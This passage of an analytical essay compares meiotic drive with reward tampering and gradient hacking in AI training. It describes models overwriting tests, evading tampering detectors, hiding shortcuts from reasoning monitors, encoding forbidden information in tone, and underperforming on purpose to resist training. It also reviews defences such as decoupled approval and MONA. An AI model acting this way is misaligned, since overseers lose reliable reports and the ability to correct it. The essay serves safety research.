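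A neutral gene right beside a driver may reach 95% of the offspring without interfering with anything. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, and it has a close counterpart in learning. Many training methods credit an action with its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next, and so on, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot happens to spin round just before it alters the counter for a reward of 1. In training, the useless spin gets a credit of 0.9 from the tampering that follows, though it isn't tampering itself.

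An ordinary adaptation increases its carrier's number of offspring without changing each allele's chance of being passed on to them. It still spreads at the expense of other alleles, so harm to rivals cannot define tampering. Rice (2013) makes a similar distinction by excluding from "genomic conflict" the loss that one allele inevitably suffers when selection favours another because it improves the organism.

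The peacock's tail is a case of gaming. According to a 2022 essay, *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?*, females' preference for long tails may have arisen by chance or because long tails indicated a vigorous male. Sons of long-tailed males then attracted more mates, which favoured both longer tails and the preference for them. Tails could keep growing until the harm to survival outweighed the gain in matings. If tail length began as a proxy for vigour, selection on males came to favour the proxy at the expense of vigour.

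However, genes for long tails don't bias meiosis. They reach half of a male's offspring and spread because long-tailed males have more offspring. Measured by reproductive success, the tail is an ordinary adaptation. It counts as gaming only if the standard is the vigour that tails once indicated. The essay concludes that the tail is not gradient hacking, partly because no agent chose the proxy. The selected-effect criterion doesn't require an agent, but the tail still fails it because it doesn't change how credit is shared among genes.

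| Case | Effect on how success is shared | Why it spreads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | Disables sperm with the rival chromosome | More of a male's offspring inherit it | Tampering |
| X-chromosome driver | Disables sperm with a Y | More of a male's offspring inherit it | Tampering |
| Transposable element | None at its original location | It adds copies elsewhere in the genome | Tampering only if the rules include one replication per cell division |
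| Neutral hitchhiking gene | None | It sits beside a driver | Not tampering |
| Ordinary adaptation | None | Its carriers have more offspring | Not tampering |
| Peacock's tail | None | Females prefer it | Gaming of a proxy, without tampering |

### Evolution has no designer

These verdicts assume that a fair share is one half, but nobody set that share as a goal. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* (Ågren and Patten, 2022) reviews a long-running argument about describing genes as if they had goals. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth, for example, praised a 2006 book on genetic conflict but objected that genes do not "want" anything.

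Ågren and Patten defend describing genes as having strategies as a way to find hypotheses, provided that mathematical models are then used to test them. One of their examples is a gene that makes a fetus take more resources from its mother. The extra growth may leave the mother with fewer offspring later. Those offspring could carry the fetus's maternal copy of the gene, but they are less likely to carry its paternal copy if they have a different father. David Haig reasoned that selection could therefore favour silencing the maternal copy, and population-genetic models later confirmed his reasoning.

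Drive passes the same test, because "the driver tampers" can be translated as "the driver's transmission share is above 1/2, and its gain comes from that bias." This answers the complaint about what genes want, but not the one about what evolution wants. The mathematics can show that a driver gets 1.14 copies instead of 0.6, but not that 0.6 is the correct number.

Treating the organism as the agent doesn't fully solve the problem either, because drivers don't contribute to the organism's fitness. Ågren and Patten cite the philosopher Samir Okasha's point that this approach assumes a unity of purpose, with all of an organism's parts contributing to its fitness.

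Meiosis had no designer, but its function might still provide a standard for judging whether drive is tampering. If selection maintained fair segregation because it was fair, then fair segregation is a function of meiosis, and a driver interferes with it. Eshel's result about unlinked modifiers offers some support for this view, but fairness may partly be a by-product of how chromosomes separate.

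### A driver is a part, while a policy is a whole

A meiotic driver gains while other genes in the same organism lose. When a robot alters its counter, the whole robot receives more reward, and the people who wanted the litter cleared lose.

Some of this difference disappears if we compare the policy with a population's gene pool instead of an organism. The robot's actions compete for probability as alleles compete for places in the next generation, so altering the counter becomes more likely only as picking up litter becomes less likely. The tampering behaviour, like a driving allele, is then a part that gains at the expense of others.

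Parts of a policy can also have conflicting interests within a single episode (one attempt at a task). Redwood Research considers AIs in which each action promotes only its own return. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and is credited equally to every action, each action's return is highest when they all contribute to that reward. Fair meiosis has a similar effect on genes, which all gain when the organism has more offspring.

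The agreement can break down when rewards arrive at different times. Suppose an early action can raise its immediate reward by 1 but will lower the next action's reward by 1.05. With γ = 0.9, the early action's return rises by 1 − 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.055, while the next action's return falls by 1.05 and the total reward falls by 0.05. Redwood Research notes that common training methods can create subtler conflicts by limiting how much any one action changes the policy.

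This is a conflict between parts, but it isn't yet drive, because the early action gains under the existing credit rule. To do what SD does, a part would have to change how training divides credit between itself and the other parts, which would be closer to gradient hacking than to ordinary reward tampering.

### The advantage ends at fixation

A driver loses its transmission advantage once every organism has two copies of it, because no competing alleles remain. Reward tampering differs in this respect, since a robot that alters its reward counter still receives the inflated reward even if it does so every time.

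The behaviour's advantage over its alternatives does run out in both cases. The learning rule changes p by αp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂). With the earlier numbers, p rises by two percentage points per choice when it is 0.5 and stops rising when it reaches 1. The robot still gets its high reward, but no alternative is left for training to replace.

The two cases still differ, because the counter stays altered while the driver's share returns to one half once it has no rival to harm or displace. This limits how long drive lasts, but the criterion concerns only why the driver became common. Some drivers can also continue to have rivals. An X driver is paired with a Y chromosome in every male, even if every X in the population carries it, and the *wtf* genes can drive again after moving to new places in the genome.

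### Can most of the genome supply the standard?

If evolution has no designer, the interest of most genes might take the designer's place. Scott and West explain that Leigh called the few genes that gain from a distortion a "cabal" and the rest of the genome the "commonwealth". A gene would then tamper if it increased its own transmission in a way that reduced the commonwealth's.

This requires a way to tell the two groups apart. In a paper submitted in 1980, Cosmides and Tooby grouped genes by how they are inherited, so that the fitness of all the genes in a set is maximized in the same way. Genes on the X chromosome form one set, for example, and genes on the ordinary chromosomes form another. This works well for an X driver but badly for SD, which sits on an ordinary chromosome and so belongs to the same set as most of the genes it harms. For SD, the cabal has to be the driver and the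 genes close enough to be inherited with it.

With that correction, the standard gives the same result as the table for SD and X drivers, since both reduce the success of most other genes. But it can conflict with the rule of the fair half. Suppose a driver reaches 70% of the offspring without reducing their number or health. Unlinked genes still reach half of the offspring, so they lose nothing. The driver has taken more than its fair share, but most of the genome would gain nothing from stopping it.

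Most genes may gain from unfair segregation, as they can in Úbeda and Haig's model when heterozygotes are the fittest. In other conflicts, there may be no majority of genes on either side. For example, selection can favor maternal and paternal genes in a fetus that take different amounts from the mother, and each set makes up about half of the genome.

The interest of most genes is therefore a reasonable standard for harmful drivers, but it can't generally replace a designer's intention. It also gives the wrong answer for the litter robot. If training credits every action in an episode with the inflated count, nearly every part of the policy gains when the robot alters its counter. Tampering would then be acceptable by this standard, even though the litter is still on the ground.

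## Has any part of a learning system promoted itself in this way?

A meiotic driver gains while most of the genome loses, whereas nearly every part of the litter robot's policy gets more credit when the robot alters its counter. The closest known counterpart to a meiotic driver in a learning system is a rule inside Eurisko, a computer program from around 1980. The rule took credit for discoveries that other rules had made and soon had one of the highest scores in the program.

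### A rule that took the credit

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko to make discoveries in many fields, including mathematics, chip design and war games. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program applied rules of thumb to produce new concepts and conjectures. One such rule was that an operation which has often succeeded is worth generalizing. Eurisko stored each rule in the same form as any other concept, so rules could also create and modify other rules.

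Each rule had a score from 0 to 1,000, called its Worth, which reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to rules with a higher Worth. It also recorded which person or rule had created each concept.

One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of about 999. The researchers were excited but couldn't see what H59 was doing so well. After monitoring it, they found that whenever the program made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. If ten rules each made one valuable conjecture, each would get credit for one discovery, while H59 would get credit for all ten without having made any.

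This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat put there. Lenat eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

### How closely does H59 resemble a driver?

| In meiotic drive | In Eurisko | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Alleles compete for places in the next generation | Rules compete for computing time | Two rules need not be alternative versions of the same thing |
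| Meiosis shares out transmission | The program assigns Worth | Eurisko had no fixed fair share like one half |
| A driver gets into more than half of the offspring | H59 gets credit for other rules' discoveries | The driver's extra copies are real, while H59's discoveries were false entries |
| Rival gametes fail or lose their place in the egg | Other rules get less computing time | H59 did not disable the other rules |
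| Carriers often have fewer offspring | The program spends time on a useless rule | Lenat gives no figure for the loss |
| Suppressors evolve elsewhere in the genome | Lenat protects a core of code | A person designed the protection |

H59 meets the selected-effect criterion for tampering because it interfered with the record used to calculate scores, and its own score rose as a result. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this looks like input tampering, since H59 apparently gave false information to the method for calculating Worth without changing the method itself. Drive is closer to changing the reward function.

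Inheritance is also weaker in Eurisko than in a population of flies. H59 gained score and influence, but Lenat does not report that it multiplied. It could have multiplied in principle, because Eurisko made new rules by modifying successful old ones. Miller and Drexler's *Comparative Ecology* (1988) therefore treats the rules as replicators that mutate and compete, and H59 as a parasite that used resources and returned nothing of value.

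A protected core works only if it contains everything that assigns scores, and the program then can't improve those parts. Eurisko's predecessor, AM, had fixed rules for judging other rules, and Lenat designed Eurisko partly to remove that restriction.

If the judging rules can still change, forbidding a rule to reward itself isn't enough to prevent self-promotion. Suppose rule A keeps getting high scores from judging rule J. Any change that makes A pass some of its resources back to J will increase J's influence, and J will then raise A's score further. Miller and Drexler call this a kickback. A and J would form a small cabal, in Leigh's sense, which gains at the expense of the other rules.

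Another of Eurisko's rules resembles the chromosome that carries both *Sd* and its sensitive target. During an experiment, the program produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. This rule was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

### Free riders among cooperating rules

In the 1980s John Holland developed classifier systems, in which many simple rules act together and compete for rewards. Several rules are often active when a reward arrives, and they usually share it. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule can then earn reward just by being active when one arrives, even if its action makes the system perform worse.

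For example, suppose four rules solve a problem and share a reward of 100, so each gets 25. A fifth rule becomes active just before the payment and makes the solution slightly worse, which reduces the reward to 90. Each of the five now gets 18. The fifth rule has gained 18, each of the others has lost 7, and the total reward has fallen by 10.

This conflict between parts is very similar to drive, because the free rider spreads by taking a larger share of a smaller total. But the free rider exploits a rule that shares rewards regardless of which parts earned them, and doesn't interfere with the rule itself, so its behavior is better described as gaming than as tampering.

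Baum and Durdanovic built a system, Hayek, in which such free riding should be unprofitable. Small programs bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and receives the next winner's bid along with any reward from the world. Suppose a program pays 12 for its turn and does nothing useful. If the other programs value the situation accurately, none will pay more than 12 for the next turn, so the useless program makes no profit. Each program also pays a small tax on its computing, and Hayek removes those that lose their starting capital.

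With these rules, Hayek learned to solve almost all random problems that involved copying a stack of 200 coloured blocks. In another version, the researchers chose each winner at random, with a probability proportional to its bid, so a high bid no longer guaranteed control. That version never solved problems with more than six blocks. When they instead let money appear from nowhere, the programs learned to exploit each way of creating it and left the problems unsolved.

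These runs are good evidence that self-serving parts can arise without anyone designing them, provided that the system keeps a separate score for each part and the scoring is faulty. They are weaker evidence about modern neural networks, which usually keep no such scores.

### What would gradient hacking be?

The loss is a single number that measures a neural network's errors during training. In gradient descent, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's parameters, or weights, would affect the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

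Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) considers a model that has its own goals and acts so that gradient descent will change it in a particular way. For example, the model might check whether its goal is still intact and perform very badly if it isn't. Changing the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would avoid doing so. A model might also steer training towards a new version of itself that behaves just as deceptively but no longer thinks about deception, which would make it harder to catch.

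Gradient hacking could also happen without a plan. A circuit, meaning a group of parameters that together perform some task, might persist because its position or structure keeps training from changing it. This seems most likely if part of the network is shielded from updates, or if disturbing the circuit would raise the loss.

The circuit is the better comparison for meiotic drive. It would be part of a larger system, its persistence could conflict with the performance of the whole, and it would need no more foresight than a chromosome has. A planning model might have more in common with a cancer, a line of cells that resists the controls on its growth and evades the immune system.

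Even the circuit is only a partial match. A circuit that resisted change would stay in the network, but a driver also becomes more common. A network's parameters have no paired copies, so it has no equivalent of a heterozygote, in which two versions compete for the same place. A closer counterpart of drive would be a circuit that spread into other parts of the network, or one that caused training to strengthen it at the expense of more useful circuits.

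### Why gradient descent leaves little room for selfish parts

Let L be the loss, θᵢ one of the parameters and η the learning rate. Gradient descent changes each parameter by

Δθᵢ = −η ∂L/∂θᵢ,

where ∂L/∂θᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter. For small steps, the loss changes by about

−η Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)².

Each term in the sum is a square, so every parameter's update either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent in this simple form has no counterpart to the transmission term in Price's equation, because a parameter changes only through its effect on the shared loss.

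Suppose a circuit produces a signal h, which reaches the network's output through a connection of strength a and adds an unwanted error of a × h. Training can adjust both a and h. If the loss is ½(ah)², its slope is ah² with respect to a and a²h with respect to h. Starting from a = h = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, one step reduces both numbers to 0.9 and the error from 1 to 0.81. After 100 steps the error is below 0.05. Training weakens the signal and its connection to the output at the same time, so neither is preserved at the other's expense.

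If a circuit has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent does not change it. The circuit persists, much as a neutral gene does, but it does not become stronger.

The AI safety company Conjecture develops this argument against selfish parts in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023). It points out that gradient descent adjusts every connected parameter at once, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, based only on the current slope. Lowering the loss now therefore doesn't protect a circuit from being changed when it raises the loss later.

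The same feature weakens the threat in Hubinger's example. Suppose the model performs normally until its goal has shifted by 0.01, and then fails completely. Before that point the threatened failure doesn't affect the slope, so it doesn't discourage the shift. A large enough step takes the goal past that point, and training then begins to remove whatever caused the failure. If performance instead worsens gradually as the goal shifts, the threat does affect the slope, but training can also lower the loss by weakening the check. Hubinger accepts that gradient descent would probably remove the check if the model ever failed because of it, so the plan depends on the check never causing a failure.

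A commenter on Hubinger's post describes an informal test of whether a fault can survive training. The commenter trained a network to recognize handwritten digits but to make one specific error, something like mistaking a 3 for an 8. The commenter also tried to make the gradients for those digits zero, so that further training on correct examples would barely affect the fault. The further training fixed it anyway. This is weak evidence, since the commenter did not try very hard to make the fault last.

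Conjecture's evidence is also limited. It comes partly from failed attempts to build small gradient hackers by hand, and Conjecture acknowledges that someone more inventive might succeed. But the mathematical argument is strong for the case it covers, in which the model learns from a fixed dataset and its outputs don't affect which examples it sees next.

### Where the search is imperfect

Real training departs from this ideal in ways that could leave room for selfish parts. For instance, engineers often limit the size of the gradient at each step to keep training stable. If the limit is 1 and the learning rate is 0.0001, plain gradient descent can move the parameters by at most 0.0001 per step. Reducing a parameter from 100 to zero would then take at least a million steps. A circuit with very large parameters could therefore last a long time, although engineers could notice that the limit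 kept affecting the same parameters.

Training also averages the slopes from several examples before each update. If a circuit raises the loss on one example and lowers it on another, the slopes may cancel and leave the circuit unchanged. Conjecture considers this cancellation harder to detect than the other loopholes it lists, which include parameters that the designers deliberately cut off from updates and regions where the loss is almost flat. Many training programs also use running averages of past slopes, so in practice training has some memory.

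Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) makes a more general case that selfish patterns can arise. An optimization process with limited information may favor patterns that happen to exploit its limits. If those patterns strengthen the conditions that favored them, they can grow until they work against the original objective. One example is a gene that biases its own inheritance and produces more and more males until the species dies out.

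A small simulation applies this idea to gradient descent. The search tries to make one number, x₀, as large as possible, and it can also change 16 other numbers, x₁ to x₁₆. The loss is

L = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼsⱼ,

where each sⱼ is a repeating pattern of hills over the whole space and ε is 0.0025. Moving further in the direction of x₇ makes the hills of s₇ taller. If those hills happen to deflect the search further towards larger values of x₇, the pattern strengthens itself.

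For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other numbers wandered. A combination of patterns then grew rapidly, and by about step 4,000 it had trapped the search in a valley. This took so long because ε is small. The hills cannot cancel the downward slope in the x₀ direction until the sum of each xⱼ times the slope of its pattern reaches 1/0.0025, or 400.

The simulation shows that a self-reinforcing pattern can defeat noisy gradient descent with steps of a fixed length. But the feedback was built into the loss, since the hills were designed to grow with the numbers they affect. Another run got stuck even though it had only one pattern, and so no competition between patterns. The search may therefore have caught on a ridge, without any selection for better and better traps. The simulation can't show whether a similar process occurs in large neural networks.

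A commenter on Wentworth's essay raises a similar doubt about Eurisko, betting that H59 would have stayed at the top indefinitely instead of being replaced by better self-promoters. That would be another difference from meiotic drive, where a more effective driver can replace a weaker one.

### When the whole model benefits

Conjecture's main argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, because there a model's actions affect which experiences it learns from. A part of the model could in principle steer the model towards situations that strengthen that part.

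Suppose the litter robot can search a park for a reward of 0.2 or a street for a reward of 1, and it chooses the street with probability p. Under the earlier learning rule with α = 0.1, p rises by an average of 0.08p(1 − p) per choice. The rise is 0.02 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.00008 when p is 0.001, which is 250 times smaller. A circuit that kept the robot in the park would therefore protect that habit by limiting how often the robot tried the street. This somewhat resembles disabling a rival, but it only delays the change, because p still rises whenever the robot tries the street.

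A whole model can use the same weakness. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that researchers made language models that deliberately underperformed, and that these models could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities.

More often, the concern is that reinforcement learning will reward a model for interfering with its tests. Suppose that a model writes programs and gets a reward of 1 if a testing program reports success. An honest attempt earns 0.2 on average, because most attempts fail. The model then finds that it can overwrite the testing program so that it always reports success. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each parameter changes after an attempt by

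Δθᵢ = αr ∂log π/∂θᵢ,

where r is the reward and π is the probability that the model would take the actions it took. The same r appears in the update for every parameter. When the model overwrites the tests, r is 1, so the update is five times as large as it would be with a reward of 0.2. Training strengthens everything that made those actions more likely, including parts that had nothing to do with the decision to interfere.

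The behaviour meets the selected-effect criterion for the same reason that altering the litter counter does. But the interference doesn't give one part of the model more credit than the others, whereas H59 gained at the expense of other rules in the same program.

Eurisko also found tricks that benefited the whole program. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a national war game tournament. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and made no difference. The fleet won, and a new fleet won in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. Eurisko had gamed the organizers' model of naval combat without altering how they counted victories, and none of its own rules had to take credit from another.

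In a neural network, a habit of gaming or tampering may be spread across many parameters that also do useful work. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a way to train a model with reinforcement learning so that such habits form in a part that engineers can later remove, although the method can fail. That part is separate because researchers directed the relevant training updates there, not because it promoted itself.

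## Do defences in training work as suppressors do?

Engineers can penalise an exploit they have noticed, replace the measure it relied on, or design training so that tampering brings no reward. Each resembles a way genomes limit drivers. A penalty can also fail by hiding a behaviour without removing it, much as a silenced driver stays in the genome.

| In the genome | In training | Who gains from the defence | What the gaming can do next |
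|---|---|---|---|
| A silencer matches one driver | A penalty or patch targets one known exploit | Genes elsewhere in the genome; the designers | Change enough to escape the match |
| A chromosome loses the driver's target | Designers drop the measure that a model exploited | The resistant chromosome; the designers | In training, exploit the new measure |
| Fair meiosis and recombination | Designs that keep reward out of the policy's reach | Most genes; the designers | Work in a way the design doesn't cover |
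| A silenced driver stays in the genome | A penalty teaches a model to conceal an exploit | Other genes; in training, possibly nobody | The driver decays or escapes; the exploit keeps paying |

### A patch for a known exploit

The silencer *Nmy* began as a copy of the driver *Dox*, and it works because their RNA matches. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) built a defence in a similar way, by training a tampering detector on examples of tampering.

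Their agent collected apples in a simulated 3D room. The simulation stored the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true one by more than 10. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true reward of 1.0. An agent whose reward did not pass through the blocks earned 14.8, though it still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident.

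When the researchers tested the detector on a tampering agent it had not seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's estimate, and ended the episode whenever that estimate exceeded one half. Earlier agents had moved one block straight to its final position, but the new agent learned to go back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so undetected.

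A penalty can favour evasion, as the litter robot shows. The robot earns 1 for altering the counter and 0.2 for picking up litter. Suppose the designers subtract 1 whenever a detector catches the altering, and it detects a crude method 98% of the time but a subtle method only half the time. The crude method now earns 0.02 on average and the subtle method earns 0.5. Training therefore strengthens the subtle method, which had no advantage over the crude one before the penalty. The detector would have to catch the subtle method more than 80% of the time to make it earn less than picking up litter.

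Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for antibiotic-resistant bacteria. They also say that patching works only if someone recognises the behaviour as bad and the designers can find a fix that doesn't break the system, then replace the running system before it does serious damage.

A genetic suppressor, a mutation that happens to silence a driver, can spread without anyone recognising the problem, because its carriers have more offspring. But it has to arise by chance, and some butterfly populations with male-killing bacteria went 800 generations or more without one. An engineer who notices an exploit can often patch it much faster. Suppressors also keep evolving along with drivers, whereas the tampering detector stayed the same while the agent learned to get around it.

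### Replacing the measure

A fruit-fly chromosome with a short Responder block escapes Segregation Distorter (SD) because it lacks SD's target. The equivalent defence in training is to stop using the measure that a model has exploited.

In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which even bad code could pass. The researchers had 10 to 20 better tests for each problem. If they had used these in training, the model would have gained nothing by writing easy tests.

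This defence works even if nobody can spot the exploit in a particular case, but it requires a better measure. The experiment represents tasks where people depend on the model for part of the evaluation, so they may not have a better measure. Dropping a measure can also lose useful information, just as shortening the Responder block may harm a chromosome if the block has other roles.

Removing a check can make the problem worse. In another of the experiments, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Some agents learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole, earning two rewards. Without the camera, an agent could collect both rewards without tampering with anything, so the designers would have to stop rewarding the second box.

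A chromosome that loses the sequence a driver targets benefits directly, but a measure used in training does not benefit from being hard to exploit, so designers have to look for a better one themselves. Training then pushes the model towards any flaws in the new measure.

### Scoring an action that the agent didn't take

Under fair meiosis, an allele has the same chance of reaching a gamete whatever it does. Decoupled approval, the method that Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives training a similar property. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, taking its long-term consequences into account. At each step:

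1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action, called the query, from the same policy.
3. It receives the supervisor's score for the query, which the action it carried out may have corrupted.
4. Training updates the policy using only the query and its score.

Suppose the supervisor gives 0.2 for picking up litter and 0 for altering the counter, and altering adds 0.8 to the next score. If training scores the action the robot takes, altering earns 0.8 and picking up litter earns 0.2, so altering becomes more common. Under decoupled approval, a robot that alters the counter with probability p adds an average of 0.8p to the score of whichever action is queried. Altering then earns an average of 0.8p and picking up litter earns 0.2 + 0.8p. By the earlier learning rule, p changes by an average of −0.2αp(1 − p), so altering becomes rarer.

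The general argument has the same form. Let δ be the supervisor's true score for the query k, c the amount that tampering adds, and π(k) the probability of k under the policy. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the average update is proportional to

E[(δ + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)].

Here ∇log π(k) is the direction of change in the parameters that makes k more likely. The last term is a product of two averages because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of the query. The probabilities of all queries add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(k) is zero, which makes the last term zero. Only the true score therefore affects the average update. Fair meiosis similarly makes the transmission term in Price's equation zero, leaving only the success of organisms.

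The argument depends on tampering adding the same amount to every query's score. SD would violate the equivalent assumption in flies, because it harms only sperm with the rival chromosome. Suppose altering the counter adds 0.8 only to the scores of queries about altering. Those queries then earn 0.8p on average, while queries about litter earn 0.2, so altering gains whenever p is above 0.25. In this example, the defence still works when tampering is rare but fails once it is common. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering violate their assumption.

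In the apple task, agents with decoupled approval tampered in 12% of episodes under one learning method and 6% under another. The agent whose reward bypassed the blocks also tampered in 6%. The decoupled agents earned true rewards of 11.9 and 13.7, fairly close to that agent's 14.8. But much of the improvement came from using approval at all. Agents that learned from approval of the actions they actually took tampered in 26% and 18% of episodes under the same two methods. They did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across them.

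The supervisor in this experiment was a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards. The results are good evidence that decoupling removes an incentive to tamper, but they don't show how well it would work with human supervisors, who make mistakes.

### Crediting one step at a time

Some exploits take several steps, such as writing easy tests and then passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce the first step because it credits an action with the rewards that follow. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), the method of Farquhar and colleagues, credits an action only with

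r = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the supervisor's forecast of how useful the action will be later. An agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the supervisor expects to help.

Suppose any correct set of tests earns a reward of 0.1, and the model's code then earns 0.9 with easy tests or 0.6 with thorough ones. If later rewards count fully, ordinary training credits easy tests with 1.0 and thorough tests with 0.7. MONA credits both with 0.1, so easy tests have no advantage. In the actual experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward than the ordinarily trained one, but its programs did better on the researchers' own tests.

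In another experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on its performance.

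MONA acts on these exploits somewhat like a crossover that separates SD's killer gene from its insensitive target. The loan exploit needs one step that encodes nationality and another that uses it, and MONA stops training from rewarding the first step for the success of the second.

MONA doesn't protect against exploits that take only one step, just as crossovers don't protect against single-gene drivers such as *wtf*. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers can usually detect such exploits more easily than multi-step ones, as long as each step is small enough to evaluate.

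The supervisor's forecast also has to be independent of what happens next. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the final decision and used the result as the approval score. The model in training again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because this influenced the frozen model's decision.

MONA also prevents a model from learning good strategies that its supervisor doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. A supervisor would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA mainly for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate, and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

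### Is dropout a kind of recombination?

MONA separates the steps of a plan but not the parts of a network. Recombination gives an allele new partners in each generation, so an allele that succeeds only beside one particular partner tends to lose that advantage. Gradient descent has no direct counterpart to recombination, because the parameters stay in the same network throughout training.

The nearest candidate is dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If each unit is off with probability d, a circuit that needs n particular units is complete in a fraction (1 − d)ⁿ of the steps. With d = 0.5 and n = 10, that is about one step in 1,000. A selfish circuit that depended on precise coordination between many units would probably have difficulty forming.

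But dropout separates the units only temporarily. They return to the same positions in the same network at a later step. A circuit can also withstand dropout if it has backup units. If each of the ten units had four interchangeable backups, all ten groups of five would have at least one unit on in about 73% of steps. Training with dropout may favour such redundancy, much as crossovers favour inversions that hold a driver's parts together.

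Dropout also doesn't prevent tampering by the whole policy. If the robot alters its counter while some of its units are off, training still strengthens the units that were on. So dropout may make selfish circuits less likely, but it is a weak substitute for recombination. A substitute is also less necessary under plain gradient descent, because a parameter changes only through its effect on the shared loss.

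### Penalties that hide a behaviour

RNA interference silences a driver without removing its DNA. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a penalty that seemed to suppress a behaviour while the behaviour was becoming more common. In a small training run, separate from any production model, engineers accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (specification gaming) to the model's written reasoning.

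According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline.

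If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. Those not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone reading the reasoning could therefore still have found most of the shortcuts, but someone counting only the mentions would have seen an improvement while the problem was getting worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

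OpenAI tested such penalties deliberately in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that one language model could detect exploits by reading the reasoning of a stronger one. Adding this monitor to the reward improved the agents as long as they were not optimised too strongly against it. With too much optimisation, models learned to write reasoning that hid their intentions, as the blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

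Concealment may have causes other than a penalty. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, and conveyed it through tone instead. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

A shortcut that a model takes without mentioning it resembles a silenced driver, but it still earns the reward, so training continues to strengthen it. *Dox*, by contrast, gains nothing from its ability to drive once *Nmy* silences it. In this respect the hidden shortcut is more like a driver that has escaped its suppressor.

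A closer counterpart to *Nmy* would be a change in training that removed the reward for a shortcut but left the model able to take it. The model might then take the shortcut again if later training rewarded it, as drive returns when a cross separates *Dox* from *Nmy*.

Concealment also affects how much we can learn from tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but a low rate is stronger evidence if the tests examine what a model did rather than rely on its own account.

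### Suppressors spread, but designers impose defences

*Nmy* could spread because other genes gain when it silences *Dox*, whereas designers add training defences to get the results they want. Uesato and colleagues added decoupled approval because they wanted the agent to collect apples, just as Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code because he wanted useful discoveries. Neither defence had to benefit any part of the program to be added.

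This means that a defence can work even if every part of the model would get more reward without it, and that training won't necessarily maintain the defence. MONA produced better programs but a lower measured reward, so a developer who compared training methods only by measured reward would reject it.

Leigh's majority argument could carry over to a learning system only under fairly demanding conditions:

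- Training gives the parts separate credit, so that one can gain while others lose.
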